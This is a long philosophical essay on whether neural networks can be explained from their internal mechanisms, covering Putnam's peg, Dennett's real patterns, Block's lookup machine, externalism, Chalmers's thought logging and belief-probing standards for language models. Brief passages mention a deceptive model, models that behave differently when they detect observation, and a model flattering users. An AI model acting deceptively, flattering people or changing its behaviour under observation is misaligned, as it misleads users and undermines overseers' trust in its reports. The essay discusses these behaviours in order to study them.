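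Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has only one type of transistor and no randomness. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's, although biophysicists have a fairly satisfying account of the single neuron, roughly the brain's counterpart to a transistor. If the brain has no such hierarchy, a method's failure to find one in the chip is weaker evidence about the method's value for studying brains.

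Jonas and Kording also concede that they used the methods naively. If they had been able to make the chip repeat a single addition, damaging a transistor would have shown whether addition depended on it. If they had started from the idea that processors contain adders, they could have looked for them. Interpretability researchers do both when they choose pairs of inputs to test a proposed algorithm. The study is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data without such hypotheses than against interpretability. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas similarly describes the study's goal as exposing gaps in understanding that arise when researchers apply current methods to large datasets. The study does not show that the chip's parts fail to explain its behaviour. Engineers routinely explain the chip's behaviour by its parts, but they know how those parts are organised.

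### Putnam's peg

In 1973, Hilary Putnam argued that even a flawless deduction from the smallest parts can fail to explain. His example was a rigid board with two holes, one square and one inch wide, the other round and one inch across. A rigid cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. The diagonal of a square with sides of length s is

d = s√2

which for this peg is about 1.33 inches, too long for the round hole.

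Someone with unlimited computing power could instead calculate the path of every particle in the peg and the board, and so deduce that the peg gets through one hole and not the other. Putnam thought this deduction would still not explain why, because it would bury the relevant facts (size, shape and rigidity) among many irrelevant ones.

In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg replied that one could call the calculation an explanation and admit that it is unrevealing. Lugg added that reducing one science to another requires only that its laws follow from the other's, whether or not anyone finds the derivation illuminating. Both points seem right, but neither refutes the more important part of Putnam's argument. Anyone who knows the geometry can work out that the largest square peg that fits a one-inch round hole is about 0.71 inches wide, whatever it is made of, whereas the particle calculation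 has to be redone for every new peg.

In *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, Haug separates two principles that could justify preferring the geometry. According to the principle of relevance, an explanation is better, other things being equal, if it contains fewer details that made no difference. If a loud cry of "shatter" breaks a wine glass, the pitch and loudness explain the break, but the meaning of the word does not. According to the principle of generality, an explanation is better if it applies to a wider range of possible cases. Putnam appealed to both, since the geometry leaves out the molecules and would hold even if the peg were a continuous solid with no molecules.

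Haug argues that relevance does not depend on generality. A ball that moves in a straight line without spinning can be described in two ways. One description gives its motion along the line, and the other adds that its rate of spin is zero. Haug thinks both fit exactly the same balls, but the shorter one explains the ball's position better because it leaves out the spin. If this is right, leaving out irrelevant details can improve an explanation of a circuit even when that circuit exists in only one neural network.

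Generality alone is a poor guide to the right level of explanation. Ned Block shows this with a computer error in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1997). An explanation that cites a mistake in the program applies to every machine running it, whatever the hardware. But an explanation that cites the hardware can also cover errors caused by vibration, which a description of the program leaves out. Sober (1999) also criticises Putnam's argument in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. Every society consists of people with minds, every such person is alive, and every living thing is a chemical and physical system. Physics therefore applies to everything higher-level sciences study and to much else, so Sober expects lower-level sciences to explain some things that higher-level ones cannot.

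Relevance is a better guide, but what is relevant depends on the case. Suppose a steel peg is 0.9995 inches wide and just passes through the square hole. Heating it by 100 degrees Celsius makes it about 0.0012 inches wider, and it sticks. It sticks because its atoms are jostling faster, which would have made no difference to Putnam's smaller peg. Similarly, tiny rounding errors in a language model's activations usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are almost tied.

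### The Martians and the stockbroker

Daniel Dennett makes a similar argument about people in *True Believers*, which is also a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*. He imagines Martians who can predict every physical event on Earth without ever thinking of anyone as believing or wanting something. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they foresee each movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone and each vibration of the vocal cords. The broker could have used the other hand, phrased the order differently or sent it in writing, and the market would have responded in the same way. The Martians could calculate what would follow from each alternative, but they would miss that all of them are orders for 500 shares, which a list of the movements wouldn't show. It would therefore look to them like a coincidence that the results were the same.

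Dennett held that "an order for 500 shares" describes something objective that the Martians would miss, and is not merely a shortcut for observers who cannot calculate as well as they can. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Dennett's example was a picture of stripes made of dots, with varying amounts of random noise. Suppose the picture has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots depart from regular stripes, one can instead state the rule for the stripes and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule only a few more. If coin tosses had decided the colour of every dot, there would almost certainly be no description much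 shorter than the full list. On this view, a pattern can be real even if it has exceptions, so there can be real patterns in people's behaviour even though they sometimes make mistakes, such as ordering the wrong shares.

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and was amused that some critics thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions while others thought they were obviously real. A more practical worry is that the argument may allow too much, such as saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that such language is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have little in common. A thermostat turns on the heating in the same physical way every time, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. But the broker's telephone call and written message do need a concept like "order" to connect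 them. By the same standard, "register" is a good description of part of a chip, because engineers can build registers in physically very different ways.

### Mechanisms at several levels

Philosophers who defend mechanistic explanation reply that these arguments apply to lists of parts, which are not mechanisms. Kästner and Crook even borrow Dennett's idea of a pattern to describe what interpretability researchers look for inside a network. They accept that nobody could individually inspect the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. But a single pattern may span many parameters and recur throughout a network. For instance, many curve detectors in InceptionV1 differ only in the angle of the curve they respond to, so one description covers them all.

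Their best example is CLIP, another OpenAI model, which learned to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this, and marking the label as the important part of the image would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. This discovery made the mistake easy to understand and let them predict similar ones. The explanation refers to internal parts and what they do, but it leaves out nearly all the weights, as Putnam would have wanted.

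Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), writes that because mechanisms are nested, researchers could keep breaking parts down, but they stop when more detail no longer serves their purpose. A software developer may stop at features, while a chip designer has to go on to transistors. Some philosophers are stricter and hold that a complete mechanistic explanation must specify every causally relevant part, including the physical ones. Rabiza accepts that explanations of neural networks fall short of this and treats them as "mechanism sketches", which omit some of the structure on purpose. The omitted details seldom matter, though they would if a driverless car's processor were too slow to recognise an obstacle in time.

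Context matters as well as detail. Williams and colleagues repeat William Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up". For a transistor in an adder, this means looking down to its physics, around to the gate it helps to form, and up to the calculation the program uses the adder for. They consider none of these levels more real than the others, so they reject the charge that interpretability is reductionist.

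The reply works well for the microprocessor, because the engineers' account that Jonas and Kording used as their standard has exactly this form. It is less convincing for the peg, because comparing 1.33 inches with 1 inch doesn't describe anything the peg's parts do. A mechanist can call the peg's shape the organisation of its parts, but the explanation is still geometric.

Interpretability has a similar case. Tracing revealed the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for particular pairs of final digits, but a short algebraic argument showed why they are necessary. The argument holds for any network whose features add up their inputs and become active above a threshold, whatever else the network contains. It improves a mechanistic account of Haiku, but no amount of tracing would have supplied it.

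The stockbroker example raises a different difficulty. The broker's finger movements count as an order partly because of the rules of the stock exchange and the readiness of other people to deliver the shares. Looking "up" can take these into account, but they are outside the broker. The number-plate chip is a simpler case, because the traffic rule that gives it its purpose is not part of the chip. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that disputes with critics of mechanistic explanation depend largely on how broadly one defines a mechanism. A definition that includes markets and traffic rules can answer Dennett, but the explanation then no longer relies only on the system's internal workings.

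### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field more narrowly, requiring its explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns only the network that computes probabilities for the next token. It excludes the software that picks the token, runs tools or combines several models, so it does not cover the element of chance in a chain of thought. An ontic explanation refers to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. It does not rely on correlations, general laws or purposes, so the traffic rule would not count. By this standard, an attribution graph is incomplete wherever it contains an error node.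 An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define how well an explanation fits a network. Suppose an explanation predicts the internal state sᵢ at layer i, and the network's actual state there is xᵢ. The explanation is faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

It is not enough to predict the output, because two different designs can have the same outputs, as with the stair light.

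Taken alone, this definition would count an exact copy of the network as an explanation because it matches the original at every layer, even though the copy explains nothing, just like Putnam's list of particle paths. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by also requiring explanations to compress what they describe in a way that helps people understand it. Dennett's test for real patterns requires only compression, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original document and not obviously easier to understand.

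How much an explanation should leave out depends on what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, whereas a guarantee that it is safe may need a much finer one. They also warn that it may be hard, or even impossible, to turn a correct low-level account into a higher-level one. They compare this to physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from those of particle physics.

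All this assumes that a network has a description both faithful and intelligible to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time and good tools. Its weak form is that they can do so for most of the important behaviour. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which no explanation could translate into terms that people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, and they leave others to define its terms, including which intelligences it covers, and then to prove or refute it. But they believe that interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true.

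Kästner and Crook are also optimistic. They see little reason to think that networks contain structure people could never grasp, and they note that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things. That record is encouraging, but it includes only what scientists have managed to explain. The microprocessor can't settle whether people could understand a trained network, because its designers had to understand it, whereas training rewards a network for performing well whether or not anyone can understand how it does so.

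At least one kind of network behaviour has no short explanation. A network can memorise a large set of pictures with random labels. Researchers might discover how it stores them, but no rule connects the pictures with the labels, so any account of which picture gets which label would be about as long as the list itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that succeeds on new pictures, by contrast, must have learned some regularity in the world, and a shorter description can capture a regularity. Their argument gives a reason to expect that networks that generalise have compact descriptions, but not that people will be able to understand those descriptions.

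## Do a system's internal states settle what it is thinking?

Suppose the auditor of the hiring model had a short, accurate account of every circuit in terms people can understand, as the optimists hope. The auditor could then explain how the model came to reject the applicant, but people could still debate what the model thought about the applicant, or whether it thought anything. Several philosophers have argued that no description of the model's internal workings could settle this, because what someone is thinking depends partly on what they can go on to do, their surroundings and their past.

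### Is thinking something that happens inside?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle rejected the view that intelligent behaviour consists of two events, a hidden act of thinking and then the movement it produces. A clown who trips on purpose may move just like someone who trips by accident. According to Ryle, the audience admires the tumble itself, not a second performance in the clown's head. The tumble is skilful because the clown can repeat it, vary it and fit it to the rest of the act. If it were skilful only because of an earlier act of thinking, that act would also have to be skilful, which would require another act before it, and so on.

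Ryle therefore took most statements about people's minds to describe dispositions, meaning what they would say or do in various circumstances. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), recalls Ryle's comparison with brittleness. A glass is brittle if it breaks easily, and the word "brittle" doesn't name the cause. But a materials scientist can find out what makes glass break easily. Even if Ryle was right about what words like "clever" mean, somebody could look inside a clever system for whatever makes it clever.

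In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly knows how to go on. They may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just written 41 and felt nothing in particular. None of these events is the understanding, because the formula might occur to someone who can't use it, and a person can understand the series without having thought of it. Wittgenstein advised against thinking of understanding as a mental process. Whether the person has understood depends on the circumstances, such as having learned algebra, and on whether they can continue the series.

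That is a useful warning against concluding that a model understands the series because its activations contain a formula. Interpretability researchers partly heed it when they require a model to use a state as well as contain it. But neither philosopher's argument rules out inner episodes, and Ryle accepted that people do sums in their heads. If the Jacobian lens read Claude's internal states correctly, Claude was doing a calculation while copying out a sentence, and nobody could have found that calculation in its text.

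### The same inner state, different thoughts

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" has a long chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and fills the lakes. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the liquids apart, a man called Oscar has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same words running through his head. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", because Oscar's word "water" still refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ.

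Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar couldn't have an exact double on such a planet. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, as it does for speakers who can tell the two trees apart.

Philosophers soon extended the argument from words to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines externalism as the view that a person can have certain beliefs only if they are related to their environment in the right way. Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) argues that this environment includes other people's use of words. Its main character is a man whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls Bert. He has many true beliefs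 about arthritis but falsely believes that he has it in his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, he gives up the false belief. Now suppose that Bert had been the same internally but had lived in a community where "arthritis" covers a wider range of rheumatic complaints. McKinsey explains that he would then have had no beliefs about arthritis.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* adds that Putnam's slogan is misleading, because thoughts can be in the head even if we identify them partly by what is outside it. Similarly, a sunburn is on the skin, even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

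The same is true of the number-plate chip. If someone moves it to a machine that draws raffle tickets, the voltage on its last wire will stand for a digit on a ticket instead of a digit on a car, though nothing in the chip has changed. This can have practical consequences for language models. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same instruction to delete old records from "the customer database". One has access to a test copy and the other to the real database. As long as both databases return the same text, the models' activations can be identical, but only one model is about to delete real customers' records. No probe could show which, so an investigator would have to check what each model was connected to, although the shared internal state explains why both issued the same command.

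### Can a reason be a cause?

If a manager rejects an applicant "because the job requires a driving licence", the explanation gives a reason that shows why the rejection made sense to the manager, and we can ask whether that reason was a good one. "Because certain nerve cells fired" doesn't show why the rejection made sense, and it gives no reason to evaluate. In the 1950s, several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein concluded that giving reasons is a different task from giving causes. They also argued that a cause must be independent of its effect, as a spark is independent of an explosion, whereas wanting to do something is connected in meaning with doing it.

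Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that reasons can be causes. Suppose the manager knew the applicant had no licence, but also disliked the applicant's accent. Either would make sense of the rejection. If the manager acted only on the dislike, the missing licence was a reason for rejecting the applicant but not the reason the manager did so. Davidson saw no better way to explain that difference than to say that the dislike caused the rejection. A reason can cause an action even if the two are connected in meaning. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition if the fire had a cause, but something still had to start the fire.

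Language models raise the same problem. Qwen3-8B gave overqualification as its reason for rejecting a job candidate, but the candidate's name might still have been part of the cause.

But something can cause an action without being the reason for it. Davidson later imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The wish and the belief caused the man to fall, but the climber did not let go for that reason. So it also matters how a reason causes an action, which is an argument for looking inside a system. Philosophers still disagree about which causal routes count. Davidson held that no strict laws connect reasons with physical states, because we work out what people believe and want partly by making sense of them as a whole. If so, nobody could simply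 deduce a system's reasons from its circuits.

### The machine that looks up its replies

Block gives perhaps the best argument that a system's internal workings matter. He considers the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything people type. Only a finite number of different conversations can be typed in an hour-long test, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding each time what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

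The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It converses as well as Aunt Bertha, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list.

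Most readers agree that this machine does not think. If they are right, two systems could give equally sensible replies in every possible conversation even though only one of them was thinking. Block would still call Martians intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from us. He claims only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, and admits that he can't say precisely what the machine lacks.

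Nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, which makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer about possible machines as well as real ones. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not its internal processing, is what shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious flaw in its conversation is that it can't discuss today's news. But Block had pointed out that a castaway who has missed 25 years of news can still be intelligent.

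The impossible size of Block's machine does matter when we judge real systems. GPT-3 has nowhere near enough parameters to store a reply for every conversation. If a model of that size can respond sensibly to almost anything, it must be working out many of its replies. Sensible replies across a wide range of conversations are therefore strong evidence that a model is not Block's machine.

Behaviour is much weaker evidence of how a model reached a single answer, which it may have memorised. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the answer alone could not show whether the model had looked up the whole sum. Tracing its internal workings showed that it had looked up only the last digit.

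Knowing that a model isn't a lookup machine doesn't settle whether it thinks, and intuitions about other machines are less firm than those about lookup machines. Block also imagines a computer that predicts everything you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks it would not be intelligent either, but anyone who believes that a perfect simulation of a thinker would itself think will disagree.

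### A log of a model's thoughts

People usually explain one another's actions by what they believe and want. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. Someone can believe that it will rain, hope that it will rain or give rain a credence of 0.25, which means thinking it 25 per cent likely. These are different attitudes to the same proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should look for attitudes like these in AI systems, because finding concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to identify the attitude as well as the proposition, because a lending model that believes a certain group is often refused loans is different from one that has this as its goal.

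Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would record a model's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log lists the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would link each entry to the model's reasons for it and to the mechanism responsible.

In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis posed the similar problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Davidson had posed a version a year earlier in which the interpreter has only Karl's behaviour. Lewis did not regard his version as a real-life task, since nobody has all the physical facts about a person. But Chalmers points out that researchers can get close to having the equivalent facts about a neural network.

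He finds that existing methods fall short. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues found activations that a model needed to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. After they edited the model to place the tower in Rome, it even advised people to fly there to see it. But if such an edit changed a model's belief, one would expect the model to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and it doesn't. Probes work only for propositions that researchers have thought of in advance, and training a probe requires knowing which of those propositions are true. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress by combining probes for names, for countries and for which names and countries belong together. They could read off facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only in a small artificial world.

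Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express an activation using a few active features out of millions. They don't need a list of propositions to look for, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions, and some of their features may not even be concepts. A feature that is active when a model flatters the user doesn't show that the model has a concept of flattery, since people can flatter without having one. A chain of thought is already in sentences, but these may be unfaithful and leave out important attitudes. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers wrote, are closer to a thought log because they describe activations in whole sentences. But they also make up details, so their output isn't a reliable record of what the model believes.

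Even with better tools, we would still lack a complete theory of which physical or computational facts give a state its content. Most theories appeal to the information a state carries or to how the system uses it. Chalmers notes that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while theories based on use often leave several interpretations open. A complete log of a system's beliefs may also be impossible, because someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and endlessly many similar propositions.

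Twin Earth raises a further difficulty because two internally identical systems would need different logs. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings or recording only "narrow content", which depends only on what is inside the system. Oscar's log and his double's could then both contain an entry about "the clear liquid around here". For the two models with a database to tidy, the entry might be "the database I am connected to". That would be enough to predict the command each model issues, but not whose records the command will delete.

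Some people deny that AI systems have minds, and so deny that they believe or want anything. Chalmers answers that researchers can use broader notions of goal and representation, which apply even to a thermostat, without deciding whether the system has a mind. He thinks attitudes in this broader sense are worth finding even if an account of the algorithm predicts behaviour better, because they can give reasons and reveal patterns that the algorithm would not. He expects the work of finding them to take decades.

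### When does a state count as a belief?

One way to measure how strongly a person believes something is to pay them for accuracy. Suppose someone announces a credence x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is p, they can expect to receive

p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

This is highest when x = p, so people can expect to earn the most by reporting their actual confidence. Someone who is 80 per cent sure can expect 84 cents for saying 0.8 but only 80 cents for claiming to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They therefore recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. The degree to which such a state can count as a belief depends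 on how well it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model ought to know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. But a state can be accurate on a test set without tracking truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs and were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

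Coherence means beliefs fit together. If a model gives a sentence a credence of 0.9, it should give its negation about 0.1, and rewording the sentence should change the credence little. Researchers can check this even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add to 1. However, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent, so coherence alone can't identify a belief.

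Uniformity means that one way of reading the state works for every subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against it, since the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false sentences can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity largely because it makes beliefs measurable, and they accept that a model could track truth piecemeal. A failure of uniformity may therefore tell us more about the limits of the probes than about whether the model tracks truth.

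Use means that the state affects what the model does in the way a belief should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it might recommend a newspaper instead. But the effects of a belief generally depend on what the system is trying to do. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two will behave very differently.

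### Testing beliefs in different settings

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes or wants. Probe results change with the concepts researchers choose and with small changes in the sentences used. More seriously, a state might meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief. For example, a lawyer may take a client's innocence for granted in court without believing in it, which philosophers call acceptance. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says and has to fit with the rest of the case, much as a belief would. But it depends on practical needs, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across situations. Distinguishing the two requires varying the evidence and the stakes, which training a probe on a list of true and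 false sentences does not do.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When a Claude model plans a rhyme, a rhyming word that it doesn't use can still influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that the model is not committed to its plan, as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a plan B open. The same internal evidence is therefore consistent with the model having an intention or lacking one.

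Their model for a better approach comes from neuroscience. Some fish produce a weak electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in it. Researchers first studied how these fish responded to electrical signals covering the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce small, local signals, whereas whole-body signals mainly serve communication. Experiments with local signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the researchers would otherwise have missed.

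Friedman and Duede want researchers to study language models in a similar way, by varying their training, standing instructions, prompts, tools and conversation length. They cite a 2025 study in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on topics such as banning single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about a topic, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. People who deploy these models can use that result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

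Such tests should also be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. Suppose a model that merely accepts a claim would act like a believer half the time in any one setting. It would pass in all of five independent settings only about 3 per cent of the time.

The problem with acceptance is a good objection to testing a model in only one setting, but not to looking inside it, because researchers could read the same internal state while they vary the evidence and the stakes. Friedman and Duede do not reject internal methods altogether, and they acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because what a person does depends on all their beliefs and wishes together, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. Block illustrates this with a standard objection to behaviourism, that someone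 who wants an ice cream won't take one if they think it is made of axle grease as a joke.

Williams and colleagues consider the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research misleading. Unusual mistakes can suggest which algorithm a model uses, and researchers can understand a component's role only through its effects on behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretation could become a richer way to evaluate models than measuring their outputs, if researchers could trust it. Why a model does something can matter as much as what it does, for example when a hiring model picks good candidates for a bad reason.

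### Why a circuit exists

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home had flown south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a mass of cold air then triggered its departure. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter, so evolution has favoured those that leave. Both answers are correct, and neither replaces the other.

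Similarly, a circuit explains how a model produces an output, and the model's training explains why it has that circuit. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have answered some English questions in Russian because it internally represented the user as a Russian speaker. That internal state helps explain a particular reply, but only the faulty training examples explain why the model tended to enter it. They also show what to correct before training another model.

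We can't tell how a model works just from what its training rewarded. Some critics argue that language models can't know anything because training only rewards them for predicting the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution only rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, yet people came to track the truth about many things because it helped. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. This is a reason to look for beliefs in language models, but it doesn't show that they have any. Networks trained on the same task can also end up with different circuits, as some that learned modular addition did, at least at one level of description.

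On some theories, what a system's states are about also depends on its history. Landau and Keren discuss Davidson's story of Swampman, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a person. If a state gets its content from evolution or learning, nothing in Swampman's head is about anything, even though he talks just like the original. Nicholas Shea accepts this conclusion for when Swampman first appears, but holds that Swampman's states would acquire content as he learned from success and failure.

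A random-number generator could, by a similar accident, produce exactly the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The resulting model would add 36 and 59 by the same steps as the original, and its attribution graph would be identical. On Shea's view, its states would not yet stand for numbers. Many people will find that hard to accept, but even they would have to agree that the two models have the same circuits for different reasons, and that no one could learn this from the graph alone.

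### Explanations that people can use

Pafla and colleagues argue that explanation should not be sought mainly inside a model. On their account, people understand a system when they can predict what it will do, check it and correct it while they work with it. They illustrate this with a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic starts with a simple score:

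score = 1.0 × (abnormal heart trace) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-heart cause)

Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Patients who score 2 or more see the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace scores 1.5 while the blood test is pending, and 2.5 if the result shows raised troponin. Any staff member can see what changed the decision and what would reverse it. Later, the clinic adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks what it would recommend if only the troponin result were different, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

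In this invented scene, the chatbot sounds reasonable, but the staff can't predict how its recommendation would change or hold it to the reasons it gives. Pafla and colleagues think that showing the staff the model's internal features would not solve this problem. Like Wittgenstein, they locate understanding in what people can go on to do. They restrict their argument to chatbots that offer no stable rules or settings for users to inspect and change.

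But the example also shows why a system's internal workings matter. The staff can rely on the score because the formula they see is the one the computer uses. If the computer used a different one, the visible formula would mislead them, as a chatbot's invented reasons can. A doctor with a patient waiting has no use for an attribution graph with hundreds of features, but someone who suspects that the chatbot's advice depends on patients' race would need to test what influences its recommendations, and might well need to examine its internal workings.

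## How far has explanation from internal mechanism got in practice?

Looking inside a model may not produce a useful explanation, even when there is good reason to look. The right explanation may be too hard to find, too long for anyone to understand, or no help in predicting or changing what the model does. Progress on one of these problems need not bring progress on the others.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

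He and colleagues could consider every pair of attention heads in models built like GPT-2. But the 144 heads in such a model make 487,344 sets of three and about 770 trillion sets of ten. To find larger circuits, researchers need a method that doesn't check every candidate.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham investigated whether such a method could exist in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks without attention, and precisely defined what researchers look for, such as the smallest set of neurons that still produces the network's output when everything else is switched off. They proved that many of these problems are intractable. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can solve them for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's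 size. Trying every subset of neurons, for example, takes twice as long with each extra neuron, so 100 more neurons would multiply the search time by about 10³⁰. Many of the problems remain intractable even if some feature of the network or circuit is small, or if an approximate answer would do.

Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest problems that a computer can solve quickly. One is to find a circuit that works but would fail without some particular neuron. The whole network works and an empty one does not, so if the neurons are deleted one by one, in any order, some single deletion must break the network. The neurons left just before that deletion form the circuit. To find it, the computer tests the network with half the neurons deleted, then continues with whichever half of the sequence starts with a working network and ends with a broken one, halving it again until one deletion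 remains. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may still be far larger than necessary.

The intractability results concern the worst case, meaning that any fast method must fail on some networks. Proofs of this kind usually construct networks that encode a difficult puzzle, and the networks people train may be easier. Similarly, Sudoku is intractable on grids of unlimited size, but computers solve the newspaper version quickly. Attribution graphs have revealed parts of some real circuits, though nobody has shown that these are the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Adolfi and colleagues, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

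### Predicting a system without running it

Even a very short explanation can leave someone unable to predict what a system will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram made this point with rows of black and white cells. Each row determines the next by a fixed rule. In his rule 30, the colour of a new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. With 1 for black and 0 for white,

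new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

A single black cell produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111, and the pattern soon looks random. Wolfram suspected that nobody could find the colour of a cell a million rows down much faster than by working through the rows. He called such systems computationally irreducible.

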